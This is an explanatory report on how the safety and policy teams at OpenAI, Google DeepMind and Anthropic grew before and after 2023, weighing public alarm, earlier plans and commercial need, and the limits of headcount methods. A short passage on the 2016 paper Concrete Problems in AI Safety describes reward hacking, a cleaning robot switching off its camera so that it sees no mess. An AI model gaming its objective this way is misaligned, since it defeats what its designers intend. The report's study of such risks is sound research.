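# Growth of safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before and after 2023

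## The companies, the kinds of safety work and three explanations for growth

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are three of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each employs people to study and reduce the harm that its own systems might cause. A safety team is a named group within one of these companies whose main job is this work. The companies also employ policy staff, who study how governments might regulate AI or represent their company to governments. These groups have grown since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, for at least three possible reasons: the public alarm about AI in 2023, hiring plans that the companies already had, and the demands of selling AI products.

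The cause of the growth matters to anyone who wants AI companies to take more care. If public alarm led the companies to hire more safety staff, campaigners and legislators can influence hiring. If the companies had already planned the hiring, the alarm added little. If they need the staff to sell their products, safety work will tend to grow where customers and regulators notice it and stay small elsewhere.

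### The three companies

OpenAI is a San Francisco company founded in 2015. Its stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit foundation controls the business and kept control when it was restructured in 2025. The foundation's interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Microsoft, the best-known outside backer, invested in 2019, 2021 and January 2023, according to the written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The main product is ChatGPT, which runs on the GPT series of large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Enterprise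 customers now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, up from about 30 percent in earlier periods, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (2026).

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging two older laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. DeepMind started in 2010 and became known for the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold. Google Brain started inside Google in 2011 and in 2017 invented the Transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models. Any comparison of the laboratory's staff before and after 2023 has to account for the merger. Its main product is the Gemini family of models, which power Google's Gemini chatbot, originally called Bard.

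Former OpenAI researchers, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its product is Claude, a family of models behind a chatbot and a coding tool, and most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance investors' profits against a public purpose. Its largest outside shareholders are Amazon, with about 14.7 percent, and Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind, with about 13.7 percent, according to estimates in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, but ordinary shareholders cannot outvote its founders, who hold 50.1 percent of the vote, or the trust that elects four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching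 $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Commercial pressure on its safety staffing is therefore more likely to come from customers and costs than from a shareholder vote.

### Five kinds of work

Alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. For example, one model can criticize another's answers so that human judges catch mistakes they would otherwise miss. Researchers call this work scalable oversight because it aims to keep human supervision workable as AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them.

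Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers in such a network, so nobody can find the reasons for an answer just by reading the code. A typical task is to find the internal signals that accompany a false answer, alter them, and see whether the answer changes.

Preparedness, or frontier safety, means testing new models for dangerous abilities and deciding which safeguards they need. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, an outside nonprofit, test whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own, according to Altman.

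Product safety is work on harms from models already in use, such as abuse, unsafe answers and effects on users. Altman testified that software flags possible breaches of OpenAI's usage rules, human reviewers examine them, and staff then warn the user or take other action. The company also screens uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and reports what it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

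Policy staff fall into two groups. Policy researchers study AI policy. OpenAI, for instance, published work with researchers from Stanford and Georgetown on how disinformation campaigns might misuse language models and what governments and companies could do about it. Global affairs staff, including lobbyists, represent the company to governments, for example by meeting legislators before a vote. The two groups can grow for different reasons, and a single figure for "policy" does not show which one grew.

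The five kinds of safety work overlap in practice. To make GPT-4 safer and more useful, OpenAI had people rate the model's answers and trained it on the ratings. An engineer on that work could count as alignment staff, product safety staff or an ordinary product developer. A headcount therefore means little unless the people who made it specify which kind of work it covers, and even careful counts by outsiders are unreliable. It helps to count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time workers count as one, and to calculate the safety share, which is safety staff as a percentage of all the company's employees. The safety share separates a company that gives safety more weight from one that is only getting bigger.

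### The 2023 surge

Public and government attention to AI risk rose steeply between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2023. Six events mark this rise.

- November 30, 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. It soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history, as HISTORY.com Editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, recount.
- March 22, 2023: The pause letter appeared. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, the signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The published count stands at 31,810 signatures.
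- May 16, 2023: A US Senate subcommittee questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Josh Hawley remarked that the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness."
- May 30, 2023: Several hundred researchers and executives put their names to a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed, as noted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center, the nonprofit behind the statement, also cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future.
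- July 21, 2023: The White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as listed in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September.
- November 1–2, 2023: The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI, by the count of the UK government (2023).

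Over these months the demands on companies became more concrete. The signatories of the pause letter wanted laboratories to stop, which requires no new staff. The White House obtained a promise of red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, in areas including biological and cyber risks. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the British government reported that before the summit it had encouraged the leading companies to publish their safety policies. Companies need staff to run such tests and write such policies.

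### Three explanations

The first explanation is attention, meaning that the companies enlarged their safety teams because the public and governments had become alarmed. Alarm could lead to safety jobs through government requests or through the companies' own employees. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind and Trying to Fairly Hear Out Both AI Doomers and Doubters* (2023), Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that colleagues who had thought little about AGI now felt the company might build it fairly soon and had become "a little bit more receptive to arguments about risk." Shah also thought that if worry about AI became mainstream, it could convince more machine-learning researchers who were able to work on the problem directly, which would widen the pool of recruits.

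If attention drove growth, teams should appear or expand soon after the spring of 2023, at roughly the same time at all three companies, and growth should weaken when attention fades. Preparedness and policy should gain most, since governments were asking about dangerous abilities and wanted someone to talk to. Recruitment time complicates this test, because a decision made in mid-2023 may not show in headcount until 2024. Attention also did not simply fade. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025 drew 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. The White House commitments may not have created much new work, since many AI companies already practiced red-teaming, as the law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023).

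The second explanation is that the growth followed from earlier plans. If so, the roles, leaders and budgets should be visible before ChatGPT in job advertisements, published research agendas or funding announcements, and the teams should have continued on their earlier growth trend, with no jump in 2023. Some safety work certainly predates the surge. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, so that work began in September 2022 or earlier, at least two months before ChatGPT. But this kind of evidence doesn't show how many people the company meant to employ on the work. A team with a leader and a budget in 2021 might have doubled by 2024 under its original plan, or it might have grown tenfold because its managers received unexpected money.

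Growth in safety teams needs to be compared with a baseline, the growth expected had the 2023 surge not happened. Nobody can observe this baseline, and it is particularly hard to estimate for Anthropic, which was less than two years old when ChatGPT appeared. A young company that is hiring for every function will hire for safety too, so the share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety is more informative than the number.

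The third explanation is commercial need. A company that sells AI to the public has to handle abuse and unsafe answers, and one that sells to banks or hospitals has to persuade them that its product is reliable. Wiblin suggested to Shah that DeepMind and other laboratories now needed safety researchers to make products safe to deploy. Shah agreed and said that alignment, or more broadly making sure that a model does good things and not bad ones, had become "the bottleneck to actually getting useful products out into the world." He is one researcher at one company, and a safety researcher has some reason to think his own work indispensable. But by his account, the commercial need extends beyond product safety to alignment research.

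If commercial need drove growth, hiring should follow revenue and product releases, and should favor product safety and government relations over research with no near-term use. Anthropic is a useful test because its sales came late, whereas OpenAI's sales and public attention took off together. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah, so the need for staff to support sales should have driven hiring most from 2024 on, well after the peak of the surge. The test is imperfect because companies use investors' money to hire ahead of sales. Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was $8.06 billion.

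Commercial need is also distinct from commercial money, because revenue and investment can pay for research that no customer asks for. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei promising continued investment in alignment and interpretability after the company's listing, and saying that its stronger financial position strengthened its resolve. If interpretability grew alongside revenue, that would fit a company spending its new wealth on long-standing aims, whereas growth confined to abuse detection and lobbying would fit commercial need much better.

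The three explanations can combine. A company may have planned a team in 2021, found in 2023 that its customers required one, and used the public mood to get a larger budget approved. Public attention and commercial demand are especially hard to separate, because the launch of ChatGPT was a commercial event that also started the public attention. Altman dated the advance of the public debate from that launch. The next product release, GPT-4, had a similar effect, and Fortune (2023) reported that the pause letter was a response to it. The companies' chief executives also raised the alarm by signing the extinction statement, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) discussed the suspicion that such warnings were a marketing ploy.

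For this reason, a safety team that appeared in mid-2023 is about equally good evidence for the attention explanation and the commercial one. So is a larger lobbying staff, since a company has reason to meet legislators whether it fears public anger or a costly law. Evidence from before November 2022 can separate earlier plans from the other two explanations. Evidence from 2024 onward, when revenue at the three companies followed different paths, is better for separating attention from commercial need. The announcement of a new team, such as OpenAI's Superalignment team in July 2023, is weaker evidence of growth than it looks, because a company can staff a new team with people it already employs.

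## How outsiders count safety staff

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish no regular figures for their safety staff. Outsiders can try to track the teams' growth by asking the companies, searching the web for employees, or looking at how much safety research the companies publish. The three companies gave no numbers when asked in 2024 or 2025. The other two methods produce numbers, but with errors large enough to be mistaken for growth.

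### Asking the companies

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the pause letter, grades AI companies on their safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index* (2024), it sent six companies a questionnaire that asked for the size of their safety teams, in full-time-equivalent technical staff, and the rough percentage of technical staff who worked on those teams. Only xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI answered it. OpenAI declined to cooperate, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not engage with the questions and referred the institute to public information. Under the institute's rules, any company that refused to return the questionnaire lost a full grade point.

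In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies for a more careful count of their safety staff. It told them to list each team that worked mainly on technical safety research, to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and to count each person once, under one primary team. According to the July edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI reported three full-time equivalents in safety engineering and one in product safety. Zhipu said the information was confidential. OpenAI returned the questionnaire but wrote only that it had multiple safety teams. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not return it.

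All three companies took part in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but their published answers contain no headcounts. OpenAI listed seven subteams and projects, including interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations and alignment evaluations. Anthropic named alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and a "frontier red team" that tests for dangerous abilities. Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, gave a figure of 20 to 30, but it included the team that refines a model after its main training, a team that presumably also does a lot of ordinary product development. Even a company's own figure depends on which teams it counts as safety teams.

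The three companies also returned the questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which again had a section on teams. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, as saying the growing participation "shows that they care." Participation is weak evidence of that, because a company can return the questionnaire without the numbers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in December 2025.

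### Searching the web for employees

The companies also declined to give staffing figures to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Her March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), was carried in full by the Indian newspaper Mint. According to the column, Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources to find people who did safety-related work, including aligning AI tools with human values, keeping the tools secure, and preventing them from sending users into psychosis.

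Glass.ai identified 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a share of at most about 3.4 percent. Anthropic had 119 of them, and the other three companies had 254 combined. xAI had reported only four full-time-equivalent safety staff eight months earlier, so excluding it would probably raise the share somewhat.

Glass.ai's count is too broad in some respects. It included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff" if they might work on AI safety, and some of them may be ordinary product engineers. It also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, in which a company pays people for reporting flaws in its systems. Bug bounty participants are usually outsiders, so they belong in neither the safety staff nor the employee total. If they were counted only as safety staff, they inflate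 the safety share.

A web search is also too narrow, because it tends to miss engineers who have no LinkedIn profile, or whose profile gives a generic title and no description of the work. Olson acknowledged that the analysis probably missed some relevant staff at each company.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but all three again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that considerably more than 119 of its employees worked mainly on making advanced AI less dangerous. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing, and Google DeepMind said that it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not respond. The dispute is partly about definitions. A count of named safety teams leaves out safety specialists who work in product teams, so a company that spreads its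 specialists across teams will look worse than one that groups them together.

The companies know their own staff, but they benefit from a higher count and did not give a figure, which would have settled the matter. If Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, their true share of the four companies' employees would be about 7 percent. For that share to be 10 percent, Glass.ai would have to have missed about two-thirds of the safety staff. That is possible if most safety work takes place outside safety teams, but none of the companies has published evidence of such an undercount.

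Glass.ai counted only once, which is the main weakness of its figure for measuring growth. Without an earlier count by the same method, the 373 cannot show whether or when the teams grew after 2023.

### Counting the whole field

A researcher who follows the AI safety field estimated its size in 2022 and again in September 2025, counting staff at companies, universities, nonprofits and government bodies. The 2022 estimate covered only work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, and left out problems such as the safety of self-driving cars. That estimate was about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and governance. The 2025 estimate was about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work.

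Both editions list organizations and assign each a number of FTEs. In 2022 the researcher relied most on organizations' staff pages, then on people who worked there, then on the author lists on their publications, and finally on LinkedIn. In 2025 the researcher used Google searches and an AI research tool to find organizations, visited their websites, and made what the researcher called an intuitive guess. The result depends heavily on how much an organization reveals about its staff, and the three companies reveal little.

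In the 2022 edition, the researcher raised the estimates for DeepMind and OpenAI from 5 to 10 each, without specifying in the note on the change whether these were technical or policy researchers. The 2025 edition lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Its non-technical list gives OpenAI and DeepMind 10 each for governance work and has no entry for Anthropic, although Anthropic employs policy staff.

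Readers disputed several of these figures. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people in 2025, rather than the 30 listed. Another was surprised by how low the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were. The researcher replied that the estimates came from published research agendas and papers and covered only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. The researcher conceded that the companies had grown fast, that the figures might be too low, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, reported about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff there, rather than the 10 listed.

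Other errors made the counts too high. One reader noticed that an organization appeared twice in the technical list, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A Cambridge research center was listed with 25 non-technical FTEs, but one of its members estimated that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of advanced AI. In 2022 a reader had argued that the non-technical count, then 93, should be about 55. These corrections matter more for the whole field than for the three companies, but they show how much a reasonable person's guess can differ from an insider's.

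Comparing the two totals is also risky. The technical count doubled between 2022 and 2025, but part of the increase comes from better searching, because the 2025 edition covered more organizations, some of which already existed in 2022. One reader pointed out that the newer edition's figure for 2016 was more than 100 technical researchers, while the older edition's was fewer than 50, and suggested that the latest count might also be 50 to 100 percent too low.

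The 2025 edition graphs the field's size in every year since 2010, but the graph can't be used to test whether 2023 made a difference. The researcher had no staffing data for past years, so the model behind the graph assigns each organization its present size in every year since its founding. For the three companies, the model gives these numbers of technical FTEs.

| Company | Founding year in the list | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
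|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 2016 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | | 30 | 45 | 85 | 85 |

The model assumes that each organization's safety headcount stays constant from its founding. It therefore shows DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in its first year and no growth at any of the three companies after 2021, but neither result is evidence about hiring. The field's total rises only when a new organization is founded, so the steep rise after 2020 reflects a wave of new groups. When a reader objected that the figure of about 50 people for 2015 was too high, the researcher agreed and gave this assumption as the reason.

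The 2022 edition instead assumed that each organization had grown in a straight line from zero at its founding to its size in 2022. That is more realistic for most organizations, but it spreads the growth evenly, so it would hide a sudden increase in any one year. The 2022 edition also projected the field's future size, and the 2025 count was higher than the projection. That gap is evidence about a baseline only to the extent that the two editions counted the same kinds of organization.

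### Counting publications

Outsiders can also look at the research that staff publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, by Lennart Finke, estimates what share of the three companies' published work concerned safety. Finke collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which begins in 2023. He had one of Google's Gemini language models read each title and assign probabilities to three topics: safety, capabilities (making models more able) and other. He rounded each safety probability to yes or no, and fitted a curve for each company to estimate the chance that a publication from a given date was about safety.

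The trends did not match the companies' reputations. Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company was mostly a product of 2023 and that a fresh evaluation might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally. He also stressed the limits of the data, including uncertainty ranges for the three companies that overlapped or nearly did.

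Some of the uncertainty comes from the method, which classifies papers by title, and a title can be a poor guide to a paper's contents. Rounding can also undercount safety publications. A title with probabilities of 45 percent for safety, 35 for capabilities and 20 for other would count as non-safety, even though safety is its most likely topic. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so two or three can substantially change its safety share for a year. The DeepMind index starts in 2023, so the data contain no earlier period for comparison.

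The most damaging objection came from a commenter, who pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not scraped. If Anthropic moved safety work to that blog over time, the safety share on its main site would fall even if its research did not change. Finke accepted the point and said he would probably have to make a second version. He had also suggested that the share might have fallen because the parts of Anthropic responsible for products such as its coding tool had become more vocal. Under either explanation, the downward trend is poor evidence that Anthropic gave safety less weight.

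Another objection is that all three companies rarely publish the research that makes their leading models more capable, because competitors could use it, but are more willing to publish safety work. Counting publications therefore overstates the share of safety in the research that goes into those models. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to Gemini, which makes its safety share look smaller than it would if only language model research were counted. The commenter who raised these points thought only internal data could answer the question. Finke replied that he would have expected successful results to be published after a delay of about six months.

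Even a complete count of publications would be only a loose guide to staffing. A post may come from two people or fifty, so Finke suggested weighting publications by the number of authors. Safety researchers he knew at Google DeepMind also seemed to have more trouble getting permission to publish, so a fall in publications could mean stricter review rather than fewer researchers.

### Reading a headcount

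Readers of any headcount need to know what kinds of work it covers, who made it, what date it describes and what total it is part of.

People who count safety staff usually have an opinion about the answer. Olson argued that the companies invest too little in safety, but Glass.ai counted broadly, which tended to raise the number and makes the low result more credible. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk, and Axios noted that several of the reviewers who assign its grades share that concern. This could affect the grades, but it has little bearing on a headcount that a company reports itself. Companies, by contrast, usually have an incentive to define safety staff generously.

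Two counts that cover different kinds of work can make a team seem to have grown. The 2025 count of the field listed 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic in September 2025, and Glass.ai listed 119 safety staff there six months later. Anthropic may well have hired in between, but most of the gap is probably because Glass.ai included product safety, security and temporary staff. A total that combines these staff with alignment researchers can't be used to test the commercial explanation.

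Two counts from different dates show growth only if they use the same method. A count's publication date can also mislead, because LinkedIn profiles lag behind hiring and departures. Job advertisements can help with dates, but they show planned hiring, not actual staff.

The percentage of staff who work on safety depends on which total is used. The institute's 2024 questionnaire asked about technical staff, whereas Olson's column compares safety staff with all employees. At a company with 2,000 employees, half of them technical, 100 technical safety researchers would be 10 percent of technical staff but 5 percent of all staff. Olson gives no employee total for Anthropic alone, so calculating its safety share means dividing the 119 by a total from another source. That total should also date from about March 2026, because an older figure for a fast-growing company would make the share look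 too high.

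## 2015 to 2022: the teams and hiring plans that existed before ChatGPT

Outsiders made no reliable count of safety staff before 2022, so the evidence on earlier plans comes mostly from what the companies and their employees published at the time. By 2017 both DeepMind and OpenAI employed dedicated safety researchers, and several of Anthropic's founders were doing such work at OpenAI when they left. The public alarm of 2023 therefore does not explain why safety teams exist, though it might explain their later size. The early record contains few figures on how large the companies meant the teams to become.

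### DeepMind's safety and ethics groups

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, discussed human extinction in public years before ChatGPT. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* (2017) includes an exchange in which an interviewer asked him how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg replied that extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that there was "a big difference" between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years.

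When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised an AI ethics board. The board convened in early 2016, but its members and what they discussed remained unknown, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), which drew on reporting by The Guardian. The board is weak evidence of safety staffing, because a company can have one without employing anyone to do safety work.

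Evidence of safety employees dates from 2016, when Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired three research scientists, Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega, into an AI safety group. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter in 2023. Leike also held a post at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had introduced many readers to the danger of uncontrollable AI. Both came from the small community that already worried about extinction, which suggests that DeepMind hired them for that concern rather than to meet a product need.

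Business Insider could not establish when DeepMind formed the group, and the company did not immediately respond to the outlet's request for comment. Krakovna wrote that she had joined the group, so it started no later than 2016. Business Insider did not name a leader or give the group's size, so three members is a minimum.

DeepMind started a second group, Ethics & Society, on October 3, 2017. Its leaders were Verity Harding, who had led public policy for Google's European business, and Sean Legassick, a technology consultant. Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that the unit would help technologists put ethics into practice and help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. The unit's work was closest to policy research, and it did not test models or try to make them safer.

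DeepMind's Ethics & Society is one of the few early groups with a published growth target. It had eight staff, and DeepMind wanted to triple that within a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). IBTimes UK gave the target as 25 and reported that six outside fellows, including Bostrom, would advise the unit. Legassick and Harding mentioned the fellows but gave no staff numbers. The target shows that DeepMind planned rapid growth in this kind of work six years before the 2023 surge, but these reports can't show whether the unit reached 25.

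According to IBTimes UK, DeepMind had been preparing the unit for more than 18 months before its launch, which puts the start of the work in about April 2016 or earlier. SiliconANGLE presented the unit as a response to criticism of DeepMind over the improper use of health data. That criticism may have affected the timing or the budget, but the launch date alone does not show why DeepMind created the unit. The same caution applies to the teams that companies announced in 2023.

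### OpenAI's first safety and policy staff

OpenAI's safety work grew partly out of research at Google. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five practical research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. Two of the problems arise when designers give a system the wrong objective. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase to cross the room faster (a side effect), or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).

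Researchers at Google Brain led the work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), according to *Concrete AI safety problems*, a post OpenAI published the day the paper appeared. The co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford. OpenAI's safety team came later, when some of the paper's authors moved to the company.

OpenAI's *Team update August*, a staff announcement from August 2016, lists Dario Amodei, one of the co-authors, as a new arrival who had previously worked at Google Brain. Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (July 2017) named Paul Christiano, another co-author, as one of Amodei's colleagues on safety work. By November 2017 Amodei was "Team Lead for Safety Research at OpenAI," according to TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017). OpenAI's safety team therefore took shape between August 2016 and November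 2017, with Amodei as its first known leader and at least two members.

The August 2016 announcement also included Jack Clark, who had worked as a writer and later became OpenAI's policy director. His arrival is the earliest sign of policy staff at OpenAI. Chris Olah, the second author of *Concrete Problems*, also moved to OpenAI and led interpretability research there until the end of 2020. The size of his team is not on record.

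### Money and motives

OpenAI asked the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to fund safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes the resulting agreement, under which OpenAI received $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and would oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

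The grant is good evidence of Open Philanthropy's motives but weak evidence of a plan to hire safety staff. Open Philanthropy considered advanced AI one of the most important risks to work on and wanted a role in a laboratory that was building it. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. The grant was general support, which OpenAI could spend as it chose, and OpenAI did mostly ordinary AI research at the time. At $500,000 a year per researcher, the annual $10 million would have paid for 20 researchers, but Open Philanthropy did not set a number of safety staff or a share of the budget for safety. Karnofsky's role was to encourage alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done."

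Open Philanthropy also reported that OpenAI's leaders shared its concern about the risks of advanced AI. It was not a neutral observer, and it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano advised it on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also recorded that OpenAI had stressed the importance of distributing AI widely at its launch, which Open Philanthropy thought might increase the danger.

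Some safety research in these years was also useful for building better systems, which gave people a reason to do it besides concern about extinction. Amodei already held this view in July 2017, when he talked to the blogger jefftk. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk (2017) wrote that Amodei thought the most valuable safety research also has substantial value for present-day problems, and that researchers can pursue it like any other area of machine learning.

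In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and two colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings. Safety researchers at the two laboratories had developed it together, and OpenAI later used the technique for GPT-4. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan that ChatGPT's alignment relied heavily on the technique, but he thought it would not be enough for systems whose work people can no longer check.

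This overlap makes it harder to tell how much of the growth came from earlier plans and how much from commercial need. A company that wanted a helpful chatbot would have hired people with these skills even if its managers had never worried about extinction. *What just happened?*, a later forum essay, makes the harsher argument that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all bent "alignment research" towards making models more capable. On that view, some of the early alignment staff should not count as safety staff. The dispute is about whether work that makes a product better at following instructions also reduces the risk from much more powerful systems, which can't be determined from headcounts.

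### The split between OpenAI and Anthropic

By 2020 Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. His departure was public by the end of that year, when Kokotajlo (2020) opened a forum discussion titled *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Daniela Amodei told Lucas Perry that Anthropic began at the start of 2021 with seven people who had moved together from OpenAI (Perry, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*).

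Anthropic's founders included the two Amodeis, Olah and Clark, as well as Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, who had studied how a model's performance improves with its size. Four of these seven had led or overseen work on safety, interpretability or policy, so Anthropic began with a very high share of safety staff. Once it hired engineers and sales staff to build a business, that share would almost certainly fall, even if the number of safety staff rose every year.

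Hilton (2022), an OpenAI researcher, argued in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that outsiders had exaggerated how much the split damaged OpenAI's safety work. Apart from interpretability, the main alignment group at the end of 2020 was the Reflection team, which had seven members. In August 2022, four of them still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. Interpretability suffered far more. Several members of Olah's former team stayed, but most of them stopped working on the subject, and most interpretability research at OpenAI ended.

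Readers of the post accepted the count but found it misleading. One said that a substantial group of engineers and researchers who cared about safety but weren't on a safety team had also left around the same time, and that they had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and other priorities. Some went to Anthropic, others to the nonprofit Redwood Research, and others worked independently. Christiano, who led the Reflection team, also left and founded the Alignment Research Center, which later tested GPT-4.

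Another reader used public information to name 13 people who had gone from OpenAI to Anthropic, including the founders and Kaplan, who had only been a consultant at OpenAI. The list included the vice president of safety and policy, Daniela Amodei, and at least three people from the policy team, including its director. The reader warned that the list was incomplete, that LinkedIn profiles often poorly reflected a person's contribution, and that it did not cover OpenAI's new hires in the same way. Hilton then added a note that the count of seven did not fully describe the split.

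The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI kept most members of one small team but lost much of its senior safety leadership, nearly all of its interpretability work and part of its policy team. The growth of its safety staff therefore started from a low point in early 2021, and some of that growth replaced what the company had lost.

### OpenAI rebuilds under Jan Leike

Leike, one of DeepMind's 2016 recruits, moved to OpenAI in early 2021 and became its head of alignment. OpenAI's Reflection team became the Alignment team. Other new hires worked on policy. One reader who discussed the split noted that Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, both interested in alignment, had joined a group within the policy team that studied possible futures.

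Hilton's post, published about three months before ChatGPT, is the best single source on the size of the rebuilt teams. He estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Researchers made up around half of the organization, so OpenAI probably had about 290 employees, about 10 percent of them alignment researchers. His alignment figure is three times the 10 FTEs listed for OpenAI in the outside estimate of the field that year, which suggests that outsiders could miss many of a lab's alignment researchers.

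On these figures, OpenAI's alignment staff grew from 7 to about 30 in 20 months, but part of the increase comes from different definitions. The 7 left out interpretability, and the 30 probably included people aligning the models OpenAI was already selling as well as people working on systems beyond human supervision. If 15 people had been doing comparable work at the end of 2020, the staff only doubled. That is still fast growth, and it happened before the public paid much attention to AI risk.

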